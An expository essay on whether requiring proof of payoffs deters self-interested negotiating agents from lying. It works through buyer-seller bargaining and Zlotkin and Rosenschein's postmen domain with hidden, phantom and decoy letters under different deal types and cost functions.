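# Whether having to prove its payoffs deters a self-interested agent from lying about them

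## Private payoffs, deals and what a lie can gain

When two parties bargain over a sale or a division of work, each usually knows what an agreement would be worth to itself but not what it would be worth to the other. A party that misstates this value can often get better terms than it would by being honest, provided the other party acts on the misstatement. Economists were writing about this problem by the 1970s. Artificial intelligence researchers took it up about a decade later, when they began to design programs that negotiate on behalf of different owners. One remedy is to require each party to prove any claim it relies on about its own payoffs. Whether this stops the lying depends a good deal on what evidence exists and who holds it.

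The parties here are *self-interested agents*. Each does whatever is best for its own payoffs and helps another only when that raises them, though it need not bear the other any ill will. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, give the example of computers at two telephone companies, AT&T and MCI, that arrange to balance their message traffic. Each program serves its own company's welfare. A single designer who built both programs could make them honest. When each company has its own designer, neither designer can ensure that both programs are honest, and if lying raises a program's payoffs, one of them will eventually build a program that lies.

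An agent's *payoff function* specifies how much each possible outcome is worth to it, net of its costs. Its *type* is everything it privately knows that affects its payoffs, such as a carrier's cost of handling a call or the list of letters in a delivery agent's sack. A *deal* settles who does what and who pays what, and it is *binding* if someone can compel both sides to carry it out. If the talks fail, the agents get the *no-deal outcome*. An agent's gain from a deal is how much more the deal is worth to it than the no-deal outcome.

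### A buyer and a seller

In a simple example, a good is worth 10 to a buyer and costs a seller 2 to supply. If they don't trade, neither gains anything. If they trade at price *p*, the buyer gains 10 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 2, so any price between 2 and 10 makes both better off. Their combined gain is 8 whatever the price. If the rules of the encounter split this equally, the price is 6 and each gains 4.

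The equal split is a special case of a rule from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, defines the problem by the set of all payoff pairs the two parties could reach through a feasible agreement, and the status quo, which they get without one. Nash showed that under certain assumptions about rationality and symmetry, the parties will settle on the deal with the largest product of gains over the status quo. Here the product is (10 − *p*)(*p* − 2), which is 16 at a price of 6 and 15 at a price of 5 or 7. The sum of the gains can't identify a price because it is 8 at every price. The units don't affect which deal has the largest product, since restating the buyer's gains in cents multiplies every product by 100.

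A simple model of haggling leads to the same deal. The negotiating agents in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) use a criterion due to the economist Frederik Zeuthen. At each step, each agent calculates what fraction of its hoped-for gain it would lose by accepting the other's current offer. The agent with the smaller fraction has more to lose from a breakdown, so it concedes. Suppose the buyer offers 4 and the seller asks 9. Accepting 9 would cut the buyer's gain from 6 to 1, a loss of five sixths. Accepting 4 would cut the seller's gain from 7 to 2, a loss of five sevenths, so the seller concedes. A little algebra shows that the conceding agent is always the one whose own offer has the smaller product of gains (here 7 against 12), so the offers move towards the deal with the largest product. John Harsanyi proved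 that two agents who both follow Zeuthen's criterion reach that deal.

So far, both figures have been common knowledge. Suppose instead that only the buyer knows what the good is worth to it, while the seller's cost of 2 stays public. The buyer reports its value, and the report is accepted without proof. If the buyer claims 4, there appears to be only 2 to share, so the price drops to 3 and the seller gains 1. The good is still worth 10 to the buyer, so the buyer gains 7.

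The number 4 is only an example. Each unit the buyer takes off its claim lowers the price by half a unit, until the claim is just above the seller's cost and the buyer gets nearly the whole 8. Because the cost is public, the buyer knows exactly how low it can go. If the seller's cost is also private, the seller is tempted to overstate it, and neither side knows what the other will claim. The table shows the results for several pairs of claims, with the true figures at 10 and 2 throughout.

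| Buyer claims | Seller claims | Price | Buyer's true gain | Seller's true gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | no trade | 0 | 0 |

If the buyer claims 4 and the seller claims 7, no price appears acceptable to both, so they walk away from a trade that would have gained them 8 in total. If they claim 8 and 4, the two lies cancel out and the price is the same as if both had been honest. But neither can stop lying alone without getting a worse price. A buyer that goes back to the truthful 10 while the seller still claims 4, for example, pays 7 instead of 6. An informal agreement to be honest is also unstable, because each side gains by breaking it as long as the other keeps it.

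A *misreport* is a false statement of one's payoffs, costs or tasks. It is a *beneficial lie* if it gives the liar a higher true payoff than honesty would. Whether a misreport is beneficial can depend on what the other side says. The buyer's claim of 4 earns it 3 more than honesty would against a truthful seller, but 1.5 less against a seller that claims 7.

Rules are *incentive compatible* if honesty is an agent's best reply to the honesty of the others. The equal split fails this test. *Consenting Agents*, a 1993 lecture by Rosenschein and Zlotkin, describes a case in which a small change of rules makes the difference. Long-distance carriers bid by computer for each telephone call, and the lowest bid wins. Suppose the lowest prices the carriers would accept are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the winner receives its own bid, the 18-cent carrier may guess that its nearest rival will not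 go below 22, bid 21, and lose a call that it could have carried most cheaply. If the winner instead receives the second-lowest bid, a carrier's own bid affects only whether it wins, not what it earns. Honesty is then the best policy whatever the rivals bid, which is more than incentive compatibility requires. The customer pays 20 cents instead of 18, and no carrier has to prove anything. Proof matters most where no such rule is available or where the rule costs too much.

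### Binding offers, with the payoffs taken as given

The idea that programs might bargain as self-interested parties was fairly new in the 1980s. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) complained that virtually everyone in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of systems of interacting programs, assumed that agents had identical or non-conflicting goals. They named this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it. Their examples of agents that would need a different approach include autonomous land vehicles from two allied armies that meet in the field, and an automated secretary that has to schedule a meeting with someone else's secretary.

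The framework uses the payoff matrix of game theory, a table with a row for each move open to one agent, a column for each move open to the other, and the two resulting payoffs in each cell. Each agent submits an "offer group", the set of joint moves it is willing to accept. Any joint move in every agent's offer group is part of the deal. If the deal contains several, a fair arbiter selects one. The agents must then carry out the joint move.

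The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the binding offers achieve. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose that both agents are rational, that each treats the other's offers as fixed in advance, and that both know this. An agent loses nothing by offering its favourite outcome, in which it defects and the other cooperates, and it has no reason to offer the reverse. The same is true of the other agent, so neither favourite is on both lists of offers. Each agent therefore loses nothing by adding mutual cooperation to its list, since the alternative is mutual defection. Both agents add it, so it is on both lists, and the arrangement holds because neither can back out.

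The paper has no account of misstated payoffs. Its agents reason from the matrix and submit only offers, never statements about what an outcome is worth to them. The second half extends the model to further games, to repeated encounters and to offers that fix only some agents' moves. The paper comes closest to strategic concealment in a passage on the game of chicken, in which an agent can get 3 from a moderate outcome and either 5 or 2 from a lopsided one. An agent that expects its opponent to settle for little does best to offer only the outcome that gives it 5. If both agents reason this way, their offers don't match and they reach no agreement. The buyer and seller with claims of 4 and 7 failed to agree in much the same way, but the agents here only hold back offers and say nothing false. Rosenschein and Genesereth suggest addressing such problems with composite offers, which bundle several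 joint moves and which the other side must match exactly.

Researchers in this line of work took up misreporting later. In his account of the early research, on a Hebrew University page, Rosenschein describes the study of incentive compatibility as separate, follow-on work, and his list for it begins with the 1989 paper. Economists had already studied misreporting by then. The collection *Bargaining and the Theory of Cooperative Games* has a section headed "Manipulation", with a 1979 paper by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian on distorted preferences in Nash's theory and a 1981 paper by Joel Sobel on distorted utilities.

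### What there is to prove

An agent bound to keep its deals can still lie about itself. In 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguished two ways an agent can lie: it can give false information about itself, or it can commit itself to something and then not do it. They ruled out broken commitments by assumption, because if one agent promises to deliver another's letter, the other can verify whether it did. They therefore studied false information.

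In the sale, the seller can count the 3 it receives and the buyer can inspect the good, so each can establish that the other kept the bargain. This doesn't make the buyer's claim that the good was worth only 4 to it any less doubtful. Payoffs are harder to prove than what an agent did after the deal, because the agent knew them beforehand and they may never show up in anything the other side can observe.

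An agent can state its payoffs without proving them. The 1989 paper adds a preliminary round to the negotiation, in which both agents simultaneously broadcast their tasks. They then bargain as if the announcements were true. A false list is no harder to broadcast than a true one, so any reason to be honest must come from the terms that the announcements lead to or from the chance of being found out.

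*Hard evidence* is something an agent can show only if the claim it supports is true. Suppose the buyer's value of 10 comes from a contract to resell the good at that price, and that nobody can forge the third party's signature. The contract is then hard evidence that the good is worth at least 10 to the buyer. A spreadsheet of the buyer's own estimates is not, because the buyer could have typed in any figure.

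A buyer that wants to seem to care little about the good has no reason to produce the contract, and the seller may not know it exists. Many payoff lies share this feature. Such evidence helps an agent prove a high value, but it doesn't stop an agent from hiding one unless someone can force the agent to disclose it. Similarly, a delivery agent that hides a real task is harder to catch than one that invents a task, because the one that invents a task may have to produce it.

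### Two ways a demand for proof can work

Requiring proof can remove the buyer's gain of 3 by making the false claim impossible to submit. The rules accept a statement of value only with hard evidence for it, and a buyer that values the good at 10 has no evidence that it values the good at 4. This works without anyone having to suspect the buyer or set a punishment. However, a buyer that really does value the good at 4 must be able to prove it, or the rule shuts out honest agents along with liars. The rules must also say what happens to a buyer that provides no evidence.

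The alternative is to let the buyer claim whatever it likes and then check. The buyer can still lie, but it risks being caught, and lying is no longer worthwhile once the expected penalty exceeds the extra 3. Zlotkin and Rosenschein took the extreme case of an infinite penalty, under which any chance of discovery makes lying irrational. Rosenschein and Zlotkin accordingly distinguish cases in which honesty is the better choice only because of a penalty from those in which it is better even without one.

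A punishment of this kind, even an infinite one, deters lying only if the lie might be discovered. The 1989 paper assumes that agents can discover false information only during the negotiation, so a buyer that resold the good for 10 a week later would be safe.

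## Three lies in the delivery problem, and which of them a demand for proof exposes

Zlotkin and Rosenschein worked out which lies can be detected in a problem about two postmen. The result depends on the kind of agreement the postmen may reach and whether a postman can write a new letter on the spot.

### The postmen and their rules

Two agents start at a post office, each with a sack of letters. Each must deliver its letters to addresses connected by roads and then return to the post office. An agent's only cost is the distance it walks, and there is no limit on how many letters an agent can carry or a mailbox can hold. The cost of a set of letters is therefore the length of the shortest round trip from the post office that passes all their addresses.

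Before they set out, the agents can exchange letters, and the exchange itself takes no walking. If one agent will pass an address anyway, it can take the other's letter there without walking any further. An agent's gain from a deal is the distance it would walk to deliver its original letters alone minus the distance it walks under the deal. In Rosenschein and Zlotkin's example, an agent whose walk falls from five miles to three gains two. If the talks fail, each agent delivers its own sack and gains nothing. A single trip for all the letters is never longer than the two separate trips combined, since one agent could always make one trip and then the other.

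In the 1989 version of the problem, both agents know the map, but each knows only its own letters and relies on the other's declaration for the rest. The bargaining rules select the deal with the largest product of declared gains. A liar still has to walk its actual route, so its true gain can differ from its declared gain.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein apply the infinite penalty only to lies that the other agent discovers during the negotiation. Each encounter is independent, so lying doesn't damage an agent's reputation. Agents can verify promises only about letters that have changed hands, so nobody can check what an agent does with its own letters.

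To test whether honesty is stable, they assume one agent tells the truth and check whether the other could do better by lying. They also assume the potential liar knows the contents of both sacks. This favors the liar, since an agent facing a sealed sack would often not know which lie to tell. They note in a footnote that telling the truth takes the least computation, which slightly favors honesty.

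### Fixed divisions and weighted coins

A *pure deal* is a fixed division of all the declared letters between the two agents. If two mirror-image divisions are equally good, the agents toss a fair coin to choose between them. In a *mixed deal*, the agents divide the declared letters into two bundles and toss a weighted coin to decide who takes which bundle. An *all-or-nothing deal* is a mixed deal in which one bundle contains all the declared letters and the other is empty.

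In an all-or-nothing deal, one agent delivers all the letters while the other stays behind. This saves as much walking as any other deal, because one agent on a single trip never walks further than two agents would in total if they split the letters. The weight of the coin determines how the agents share the saving, much as the price did in the sale. The product of their gains is largest when the gains are equal.

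The weight follows from this. Suppose that delivering its own declared letters would cost agent 1 *x* and agent 2 *y*, and that a single trip for all of them costs *z*. The saving is *x* + *y* − *z*, and each agent should get half. If agent 1 makes the trip with probability *p*, its expected gain is *x* − *pz*. Setting this equal to half the saving gives

*p* = (*z* + *x* − *y*) / 2*z*.

The agent that declares more work has to accept a greater chance of doing everything. If the two declare equal costs, a fair coin decides which of them does everything.

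The argument holds only if agents care about nothing except their expected walking distance. Such an agent is indifferent between a certain walk of 4 and an even chance of walking 8 or nothing, whereas a more cautious one would prefer the certain walk. The argument also does not account for time. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that two agents that divide the letters may finish sooner, and that an agent that has to wait at the post office until the other returns might prefer to do some of the work itself.

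### Hiding a letter

The 1989 example of a *hidden letter* uses a loop of eight roads, each of length 1. The post office and seven addresses, B to H, lie in order around the loop. Agent 1 has a letter for B, which is next to the post office, and one for F, which is three roads away in the other direction. Agent 2 has one letter for E, on the far side of the loop. Each agent would have to walk 8 to deliver its own letters. One trip around the loop is also 8 long and passes every address.

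If both agents are honest, the best they can do is send one of them around the loop with all three letters. They flip a fair coin to choose which one goes. Each expects to walk 4 instead of 8, so each gains 4.

Now suppose agent 1 hides its letter for B. It then appears to need a walk of only 6, to F and back. Under pure deals, the rules can't send it around the loop, because no agent would agree to walk 8 to avoid a walk of 6. Agent 2 has to go to E anyway and can pass F without walking any farther. The only acceptable and efficient deal is therefore for agent 2 to take both declared letters while agent 1 apparently does nothing. Agent 1 then walks to B and back, a distance of 2, and its true gain is 6 instead of 4.

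Agent 2 still walks 8, so the deal leaves it no worse off than working alone, but it loses the 4 it would have gained with an honest partner. The liar gains only 2 of this. The other 2 is wasted, because the agents walk 10 in total when a single walk of 8 would have delivered everything.

The same lie fails under an all-or-nothing deal. The declared distances are 6 and 8 and the joint trip is 8, so the formula gives agent 1 a 3/8 chance of making the trip. If it goes, it can deliver the hidden letter on the way; if it doesn't, it still has to walk 2 to deliver that letter. Its expected walk is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25, so its gain is 3.75 instead of 4. Hiding the letter lowers its chance of making the long trip from 1/2 to 3/8, which shortens its expected walk by 1, but the secret walk to B adds 2 with probability 5/8, or 1.25 on average.

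Agent 2 never discovers the lie during the negotiation under either kind of deal, because it doesn't know that there is another letter to ask for, so detection doesn't explain the fall from 4 to 3.75. Agent 2 might later see agent 1 walking to B after supposedly getting the day off, but these rules don't penalize a lie discovered after the negotiation. In their 1996 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that an agent never gains by hiding a letter in the postmen problem if the agents use all-or-nothing deals. Their proof relies on the form of the deal, not on the penalty.

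Under pure deals, the liar may not even need an extra trip to deliver a hidden letter. In another of their examples, both agents have letters for the same two addresses, one at distance 1 from the post office and the other at distance 2 on a separate road. Honest agents take one address each and toss a coin for the nearer one. The winner gains 4 and the other gains 2, so each expects 3. If agent 1 hides its letter for the nearer address, the rules send it there with agent 2's letter. It delivers its own at the same time and gains 4 for certain.

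Randomness alone doesn't remove the benefit of hiding letters. In 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that no *safe lie* (one that can't be discovered under the rules) is beneficial if the agents always settle on an all-or-nothing deal. They conjectured, wrongly, that the same was true for mixed deals in general. A follow-up paper, *The case of the lying postman* (1993), reports that hiding letters can benefit an agent when the negotiation is over mixed deals.

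An example in the 1996 paper shows why. Six addresses lie on separate roads, each at distance 1 from the post office. Each agent has letters for five of the six, so each would walk 10 alone, while one trip to all six is a walk of 12. If both are honest, they save 8 in total and each gains 4. If agent 1 hides a letter for an address that agent 2 also has to visit, the declared saving falls to 6, so each agent should appear to gain 3. One mixed deal that achieves this splits the addresses into bundles of two and four and gives agent 1 the smaller bundle with probability 3/4.

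If the hidden address is in the smaller bundle, agent 1 usually passes it anyway. It walks 4 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, so its true gain is 10 − 3 − 2.5 = 4.5. An all-or-nothing deal would reduce its gain to about 3.83. Even with a random choice between these two deals, agent 1 expects about 4.17, still more than it gets by being honest. Agent 2 has no proof to ask for in any of these cases, so a larger penalty would not help.

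### Inventing a letter

A *phantom letter* is one that an agent declares but doesn't have and can't produce. Unlike an agent that hides a letter, one that declares a phantom letter makes a claim that others could test, though under pure deals they might never do so.

In the earlier example, two addresses lie at distances 1 and 2 on separate roads, and both agents have letters for both. Honest agents each expect to gain 3. Now agent 1 falsely claims to have another letter, for an address 3 units beyond the nearer one, which raises its declared cost from 6 to 12. Agent 2 won't agree to visit the new address, because the round trip would cost 8 and it can deliver all its own letters for 6. Agent 1 therefore has to take that road, so it also delivers the letters for the nearer address, which is on the way. Agent 2 goes to the address at distance 2.

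In fact, agent 1 walks 1 unit, delivers the letters and goes home. It gains 4, while agent 2's expected gain falls from 3 to 2. Agent 1 supposedly keeps the phantom letter in its own sack throughout, so agent 2 has no reason to ask for it and no way to check whether agent 1 delivered it.

Requiring agents to show every declared letter before the bargaining starts would stop this, but the rules of the postmen problem include no such inspection. An agent has to prove that a letter exists only when it must hand the letter to the other agent, and the pure deal here assigns the phantom letter to the agent that invented it.

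An all-or-nothing deal makes the handover possible. With declared costs of 12 and 6 and a joint trip of 12, the formula gives agent 1 a probability of (12 + 12 − 6)/24 = 3/4 of doing everything. In the remaining quarter of cases, agent 2 has to deliver all the letters, so it asks for the one to the distant address, which agent 1 can't produce. Because the agents exchange letters at the post office before setting out, Zlotkin and Rosenschein count the lie as discovered during the negotiation. With an infinite penalty, a 1/4 chance of being caught is more than enough to rule the lie out.

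However, agent 1 would do worse with this particular lie than with honesty even if there were no penalty. Because it claimed to have more work, the coin is weighted against it, and with probability 3/4 it has to walk 6 to deliver the real letters. It therefore walks 4.5 on average and gains 1.5, half of what it would have gained honestly. Since the weighting is enough to deter this lie, we can learn little from the example about how much the demand for the letter contributes.

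Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved in 1996 that every phantom letter in the postmen problem has some positive probability of discovery under mixed deals. An all-or-nothing deal is always among the best mixed deals, so the agents may settle on one, and the coin toss may then assign the phantom letter to the honest agent. The probability of discovery may be small, so the theorem guarantees only that a severe enough penalty will make the lie unprofitable.

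### Writing a letter on demand

The 1989 paper examined hidden and phantom letters. Later work added the *decoy letter*, which, like a phantom letter, doesn't exist when the agent declares it, but which the agent can make on demand. In their 1993 lecture, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine a postman who, when asked to hand over such a letter, quickly scribbles a note to "Resident" about a sweepstakes. The other agent gets a letter with the right address and has no grounds for complaint.

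The 1996 example uses a ring of seven roads, each of length 1, with the post office and addresses B to G around it. A shortcut across the ring runs from the post office through an address H to D, and its two roads are also of length 1. Agent 1 has letters for D, E, F and G and can deliver them in a trip of length 6 by using the shortcut. Agent 2 has letters for B and C, which take a trip of length 4. Delivering all six letters takes a trip of length 7 around the ring.

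If both are honest, they save 6 + 4 − 7 = 3 and gain 1.5 each. Agent 1 makes the trip with probability (7 + 6 − 4)/14 = 9/14.

Agent 1 now claims to have a letter for H as well. It already passes H when it uses the shortcut, so its declared cost stays at 6. But the trip around the ring doesn't pass H, and a detour to it adds 2, so the joint trip appears to cost 9. The apparent saving is only 1, each agent appears to gain 0.5, and agent 1's chance of making the trip falls to (9 + 6 − 4)/18 = 11/18.

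When agent 1 has to make the trip, it ignores H and walks 7. Its true expected gain is 6 − 7 × 11/18 = 31/18, or about 1.72, compared with 1.5 if it is honest. When agent 2 loses the coin toss, it walks 9, including a detour of 2 to deliver a worthless letter, so its gain really is only 0.5.

Rewriting the formula as *p* = 1/2 + (*x* − *y*)/(2*z*) shows why the odds moved. Agent 1 has more work of its own than agent 2, so it starts with more than an even chance of making the trip. A larger apparent joint cost *z* moves this chance back towards 1/2. The same lie would hurt the agent with less work, because its chance would rise towards 1/2.

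This makes the decoy easier to use than the other lies. In the earlier examples, the liar needed to know what was in the other sack, but here agent 1 needs to know only that its cost is higher than agent 2's. It can then declare decoy letters for addresses on its own route, which don't raise its declared cost. Agent 1 benefits if the decoys raise the joint cost, and nothing changes if they don't. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that an agent in this position can always construct a decoy lie that may help it and can't harm it.

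The trick works only because the roads form loops, which allow H to be on agent 1's best route but not on the best route for all the letters. On a map without loops, there is only one way to reach each address, so an agent delivering everything also passes anything that agent 1 would pass on its own round. *The case of the lying postman* shows that on such maps, an agent can't gain from any combination of hidden, phantom and decoy letters under all-or-nothing deals.

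The decoy also reveals a condition on the 1989 theorem. A decoy letter is safe, and it can be beneficial under an all-or-nothing deal, which the theorem appears to rule out. But in the 1989 version, an agent could not hand over a letter that didn't exist. Zlotkin and Rosenschein state the condition explicitly in 1996, writing that all-or-nothing deals with a penalty for discovered lies make honesty stable in the postmen problem if agents can't generate decoy tasks.

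### The same lie with and without a letter to show

The letter for H tests the effect of a demand for proof more cleanly than the phantom example did. Here the liar gains as long as nobody exposes the lie, so any deterrent effect must come from the demand itself. Zlotkin and Rosenschein don't make this comparison, but the calculation below does so using their figures.

Suppose agent 1 declares the letter for H as before but cannot write one. With probability 7/18, the coin assigns the trip to agent 2, who asks for the letter. Assume that the deal still goes ahead, so agent 2 delivers the real letters, and that agent 1 pays a fine *F*, in units of walking. Agent 1 loses 1 if it makes the trip itself, since it walks 7 instead of 6, and gains 6 − *F* if agent 2 makes the trip.

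| What agent 1 does | Chance it makes the trip | Gain if it does | Gain if agent 2 does | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the truth | 9/14 | −1 | 6 | 27/18 = 1.5 |
| Declares a letter for H and can write it | 11/18 | −1 | 6 | 31/18 ≈ 1.72 |
| Declares a letter for H and can't write it | 11/18 | −1 | 6 − *F* | (31 − 7*F*)/18 |

The lie is worth 4/18 more than honesty before any fine, and agent 1 pays the fine with probability 7/18. The two options are equal when 7*F* = 4, so any fine above 4/7, or about 0.57, makes honesty the better choice. That threshold is less than a tenth of the distance agent 1 would have to walk on its own, so the penalty doesn't need to be infinite here. If discovery cancelled the deal, no fine would be needed, because agent 1 would lose 1 whenever it made the trip and gain nothing otherwise.

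If agent 1 can write the letter, it hands one over and never pays the fine, so its expected gain is 31/18 whether the fine is 1 or a million. Only agent 1's ability to satisfy the request for the letter has changed from before, while the lie, the odds and the request are the same.

The cost of making the letter does matter. Suppose writing one costs agent 1 an amount *m*. If agent 1 writes the letter only when agent 2 asks for it, it bears this cost in exactly the cases where it would otherwise have paid the fine, and lying is no longer profitable once *m* exceeds 4/7. If it has to prepare the letter in advance, it bears the cost every time, and lying is no longer profitable once *m* exceeds 2/9. Evidence that is costly to fabricate can therefore deter a liar even if no one can detect the fabrication.

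As Zlotkin and Rosenschein note, decoys are easier to generate in some settings than in others. In one of their other examples, two neighbours share the school run. Either could claim to have another child, but neither could produce one at the door. In another, two programs share the work of searching a database, and each can add a query with almost no effort. A scheduling program that claims its owner is busy, an example from the 1993 lecture, is probably somewhere in between. It can easily add an appointment to the owner's calendar, but producing another person who expects to attend would be harder.

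### What handing over a letter proves

A letter for H proves only that such a letter exists when agent 2 asks for it. But the bargaining relied on the claim that agent 1 already had to deliver a letter to H when the talks began. A decoy looks the same as a genuine task at the handover, so the letter isn't hard evidence of that claim.

Better evidence could close this gap. Suppose the post office stamped every letter before it filled the sacks, and neither agent could forge the stamp. Agent 1 could still write a letter to H, but agent 2 would see that it had no stamp. The decoy would then be no safer than a phantom, and a fine above 4/7 would again be enough.

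The stamp would not expose the hidden letter on the loop. Agent 1 declares its letter for F and, if asked, shows a real letter with a real stamp. Agent 2 could expose the lie only if it knew that agent 1's sack also contains a letter for B.

Suppose the post office told each agent how many letters the other had. Without the stamp, this wouldn't be enough. Agent 1 has two letters, so it could declare the one for F and a decoy for G, which is on the way to F. Its declared cost would still be 6, and the joint trip would still cost 8. Under pure deals, agent 2 would go around the loop as before, and agent 1 would walk to B and again gain 6. With both the count and the stamp, agent 1 would have to show two stamped letters, and the only two it has are the real ones.

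The stamp helps agent 2 test a letter that agent 1 presents and reject it if agent 1 made it up. Agent 2 can use the count to detect that something is missing, which agent 1 has no reason to volunteer and agent 2 can't discover by asking to see the declared letters.

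## When the form of the deal makes honesty pay without proof

On the loop of eight roads, an all-or-nothing deal removed the gain from hiding the letter, even though nobody could have discovered the lie. Whether such a deal removes the gain from lying in other problems depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein sort bargaining problems by their cost functions and work out, for each class, which lies can benefit the liar under which deals. In all of these problems, each agent has a list of tasks that it could complete alone. Only the lists are private, and both agents know what any list would cost.

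### Three ways for costs to combine

Let cost(*X*) be the least one agent must spend to complete every task on a list *X*. The cost of an empty list is zero, and adding tasks never lowers the cost.

Costs are *subadditive* if, for any two lists *X* and *Y*,

cost(*X* ∪ *Y*) ≤ cost(*X*) + cost(*Y*),

where *X* ∪ *Y* contains every task on either list. The postmen's costs are subadditive, but only because every round ends back at the post office. Suppose that couriers may stop at their last address, and that two addresses lie 1 unit from the depot in opposite directions. Each address costs 1 alone, but the two together cost 3.

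Costs are *concave* if extra tasks never add more to a list than to a part of that list. If *Y* contains everything in *X*, then for any further list *Z*,

cost(*Y* ∪ *Z*) − cost(*Y*) ≤ cost(*X* ∪ *Z*) − cost(*X*).

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example is a shared personnel database, where work is measured in database operations. One program needs the records of women who earn over $50,000, and another needs those of women with more than ten years' seniority. A program that handles both queries can extract the records of all women once and use them for both, so the more queries a program already has, the less work a new one tends to add.

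The postmen's costs are not always concave. For example, the decoy letter for H added nothing to agent 1's own round but added 2 to the round for all the letters. On a map without loops the costs are concave, because an extra address adds twice its distance from the nearest point already on the round, and that distance never increases when the round includes more addresses.

Costs are *modular* if only the overlap between two lists saves anything:

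cost(*X* ∪ *Y*) = cost(*X*) + cost(*Y*) − cost(*X* ∩ *Y*),

where *X* ∩ *Y* contains the tasks on both lists. Faxes are an example. Connecting to a number has a fixed charge, and once the line is open any number of faxes can go through. If one list costs 5, another costs 4 and the numbers on both cost 2, all the faxes together cost 7. The postmen's costs are also modular on a star-shaped map, where every address has its own road from the post office.

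Modular costs are always concave, and concave costs are always subadditive. An honesty guarantee for subadditive costs therefore also holds for concave and modular costs, and an example of a profitable lie with modular costs is also an example for concave and subadditive costs.

### Twenty-seven combinations

The table covers three kinds of lie, three kinds of deal and three classes of cost function, for two agents. It assumes the bargaining rules from the delivery problem, known as a *product-maximizing mechanism*. Zlotkin and Rosenschein established eight of the entries directly and inferred the rest from them.

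| Costs | Deal | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subadditive | Pure | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | never pays (see below) | penalty deters it | can pay |
| Subadditive | Mixed | can pay | penalty deters it | can pay |
| Concave | Pure | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | never pays (see below) | never pays | never pays |
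| Concave | Mixed | can pay | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | Pure | can pay | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | never pays (see below) | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | Mixed | can pay | never pays | never pays |

"Can pay" means that an agent can gain from the lie in at least one situation in the class. It doesn't indicate how often lying is worthwhile. "Never pays" means that an agent facing an honest partner can't gain from the lie in any situation in the class, even if nobody ever discovers it. Three of these entries need a condition that the 1996 paper leaves out, as the proof below shows.

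Only the two entries marked "penalty deters it" depend on proof. Both concern phantom tasks with subadditive costs, under all-or-nothing or mixed deals, where the liar may have to hand the task over. The only proof the rules demand is the handover of a task, and in the twelve "can pay" entries that demand doesn't stop the lie.

### Invented tasks when costs are concave

When costs are concave, an agent gains nothing by inventing tasks under all-or-nothing deals or mixed deals in general. Suppose agent 1 adds decoys to its list. They raise the joint cost by no more than they raise its own declared cost, because the joint list is longer. The declared saving is the sum of the two separate costs minus the joint cost, so it can't shrink.

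The rules divide the declared saving equally. Agent 2 was honest, so its share is a real gain, and this gain is at least as large as it would have been if agent 1 had been honest too. The two agents' combined real gain can't be larger than it would have been under honesty, because an honest deal already wastes nothing. Agent 1 therefore gets no more than it would have by being honest.

This argument doesn't require anyone to produce a letter as proof. It also covers phantom tasks, since a phantom is the same false declaration with a risk of exposure added. With modular costs, Zlotkin and Rosenschein extend the result on invented tasks to pure deals, so inventing a fax is useless even when the agents simply divide the list.

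### The proof about hidden tasks, and a missing condition

The 1996 paper also has a theorem that hiding tasks never pays under all-or-nothing deals if costs are subadditive. Let *a* be the cost of agent 1's list, *b* the cost of agent 2's list and *c* the cost of both lists together. As in the delivery problem, the coin gives agent 1 all the work with probability

*p* = (*c* + *a* − *b*) / 2*c*.

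Its expected cost is *pc*, or (*c* + *a* − *b*)/2.

Now agent 1 hides some tasks that would cost *h* on their own. Its declared cost falls by *d*, to *a* − *d*, and the joint cost falls by *e*, to *c* − *e*. The coin's new weight is

*q* = (*c* − *e* + *a* − *d* − *b*) / 2(*c* − *e*).

If agent 1 loses the toss, it does everything, including the hidden tasks, at a cost of *c*. If it wins, it still has to do the hidden tasks, at a cost of *h*. Its expected cost is therefore *qc* + (1 − *q*)*h*. Subtracting the honest figure and simplifying gives the change in cost that the lie causes:

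*qe* + (1 − *q*)*h* − (*d* + *e*)/2.

Subadditivity implies that *h* is at least as large as both *d* and *e*, since agent 1 could always do the declared tasks first and the hidden ones separately. There are then two possibilities:

- If *e* ≥ *d*, the change is at least (*e* − *d*)/2, which is never negative. Lying doesn't pay.
- If *d* > *e*, the change is at least (1/2 − *q*)(*d* − *e*). This is never negative as long as *q* ≤ 1/2.

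The letter for B on the loop is an example of the second possibility. There *d* = 2, *e* = 0, *h* = 2 and *q* = 3/8, so the change is 5/4 − 1 = 1/4. This matches the rise in agent 1's expected walk from 4 to 4.25.

However, *q* exceeds 1/2 if agent 1's list still costs more than agent 2's after the lie. Zlotkin and Rosenschein state no condition that excludes this case. At the end of their proof, they replace the factor multiplying *b* − *a* with a smaller one, which is valid only if *b* is at least as large as *a*.

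A star-shaped map shows that the condition matters. Five addresses lie on separate roads, each 1 unit from the post office. Agent 1 has letters for all five and agent 2 has letters for two of them. The costs are *a* = 10, *b* = 4 and *c* = 10. If both are honest, agent 1 makes the trip with probability 0.8, so it expects to walk 8 units and gains 2.

Suppose agent 1 hides its letter for one of the two shared addresses. Its declared cost falls to 8 and the joint cost stays at 10, so its chance of making the trip falls to 0.7. With probability 0.3 it stays behind and must walk a distance of 2 to deliver the hidden letter. Its expected walk is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so its gain rises from 2 to 2.4, while agent 2's gain falls from 2 to 1.

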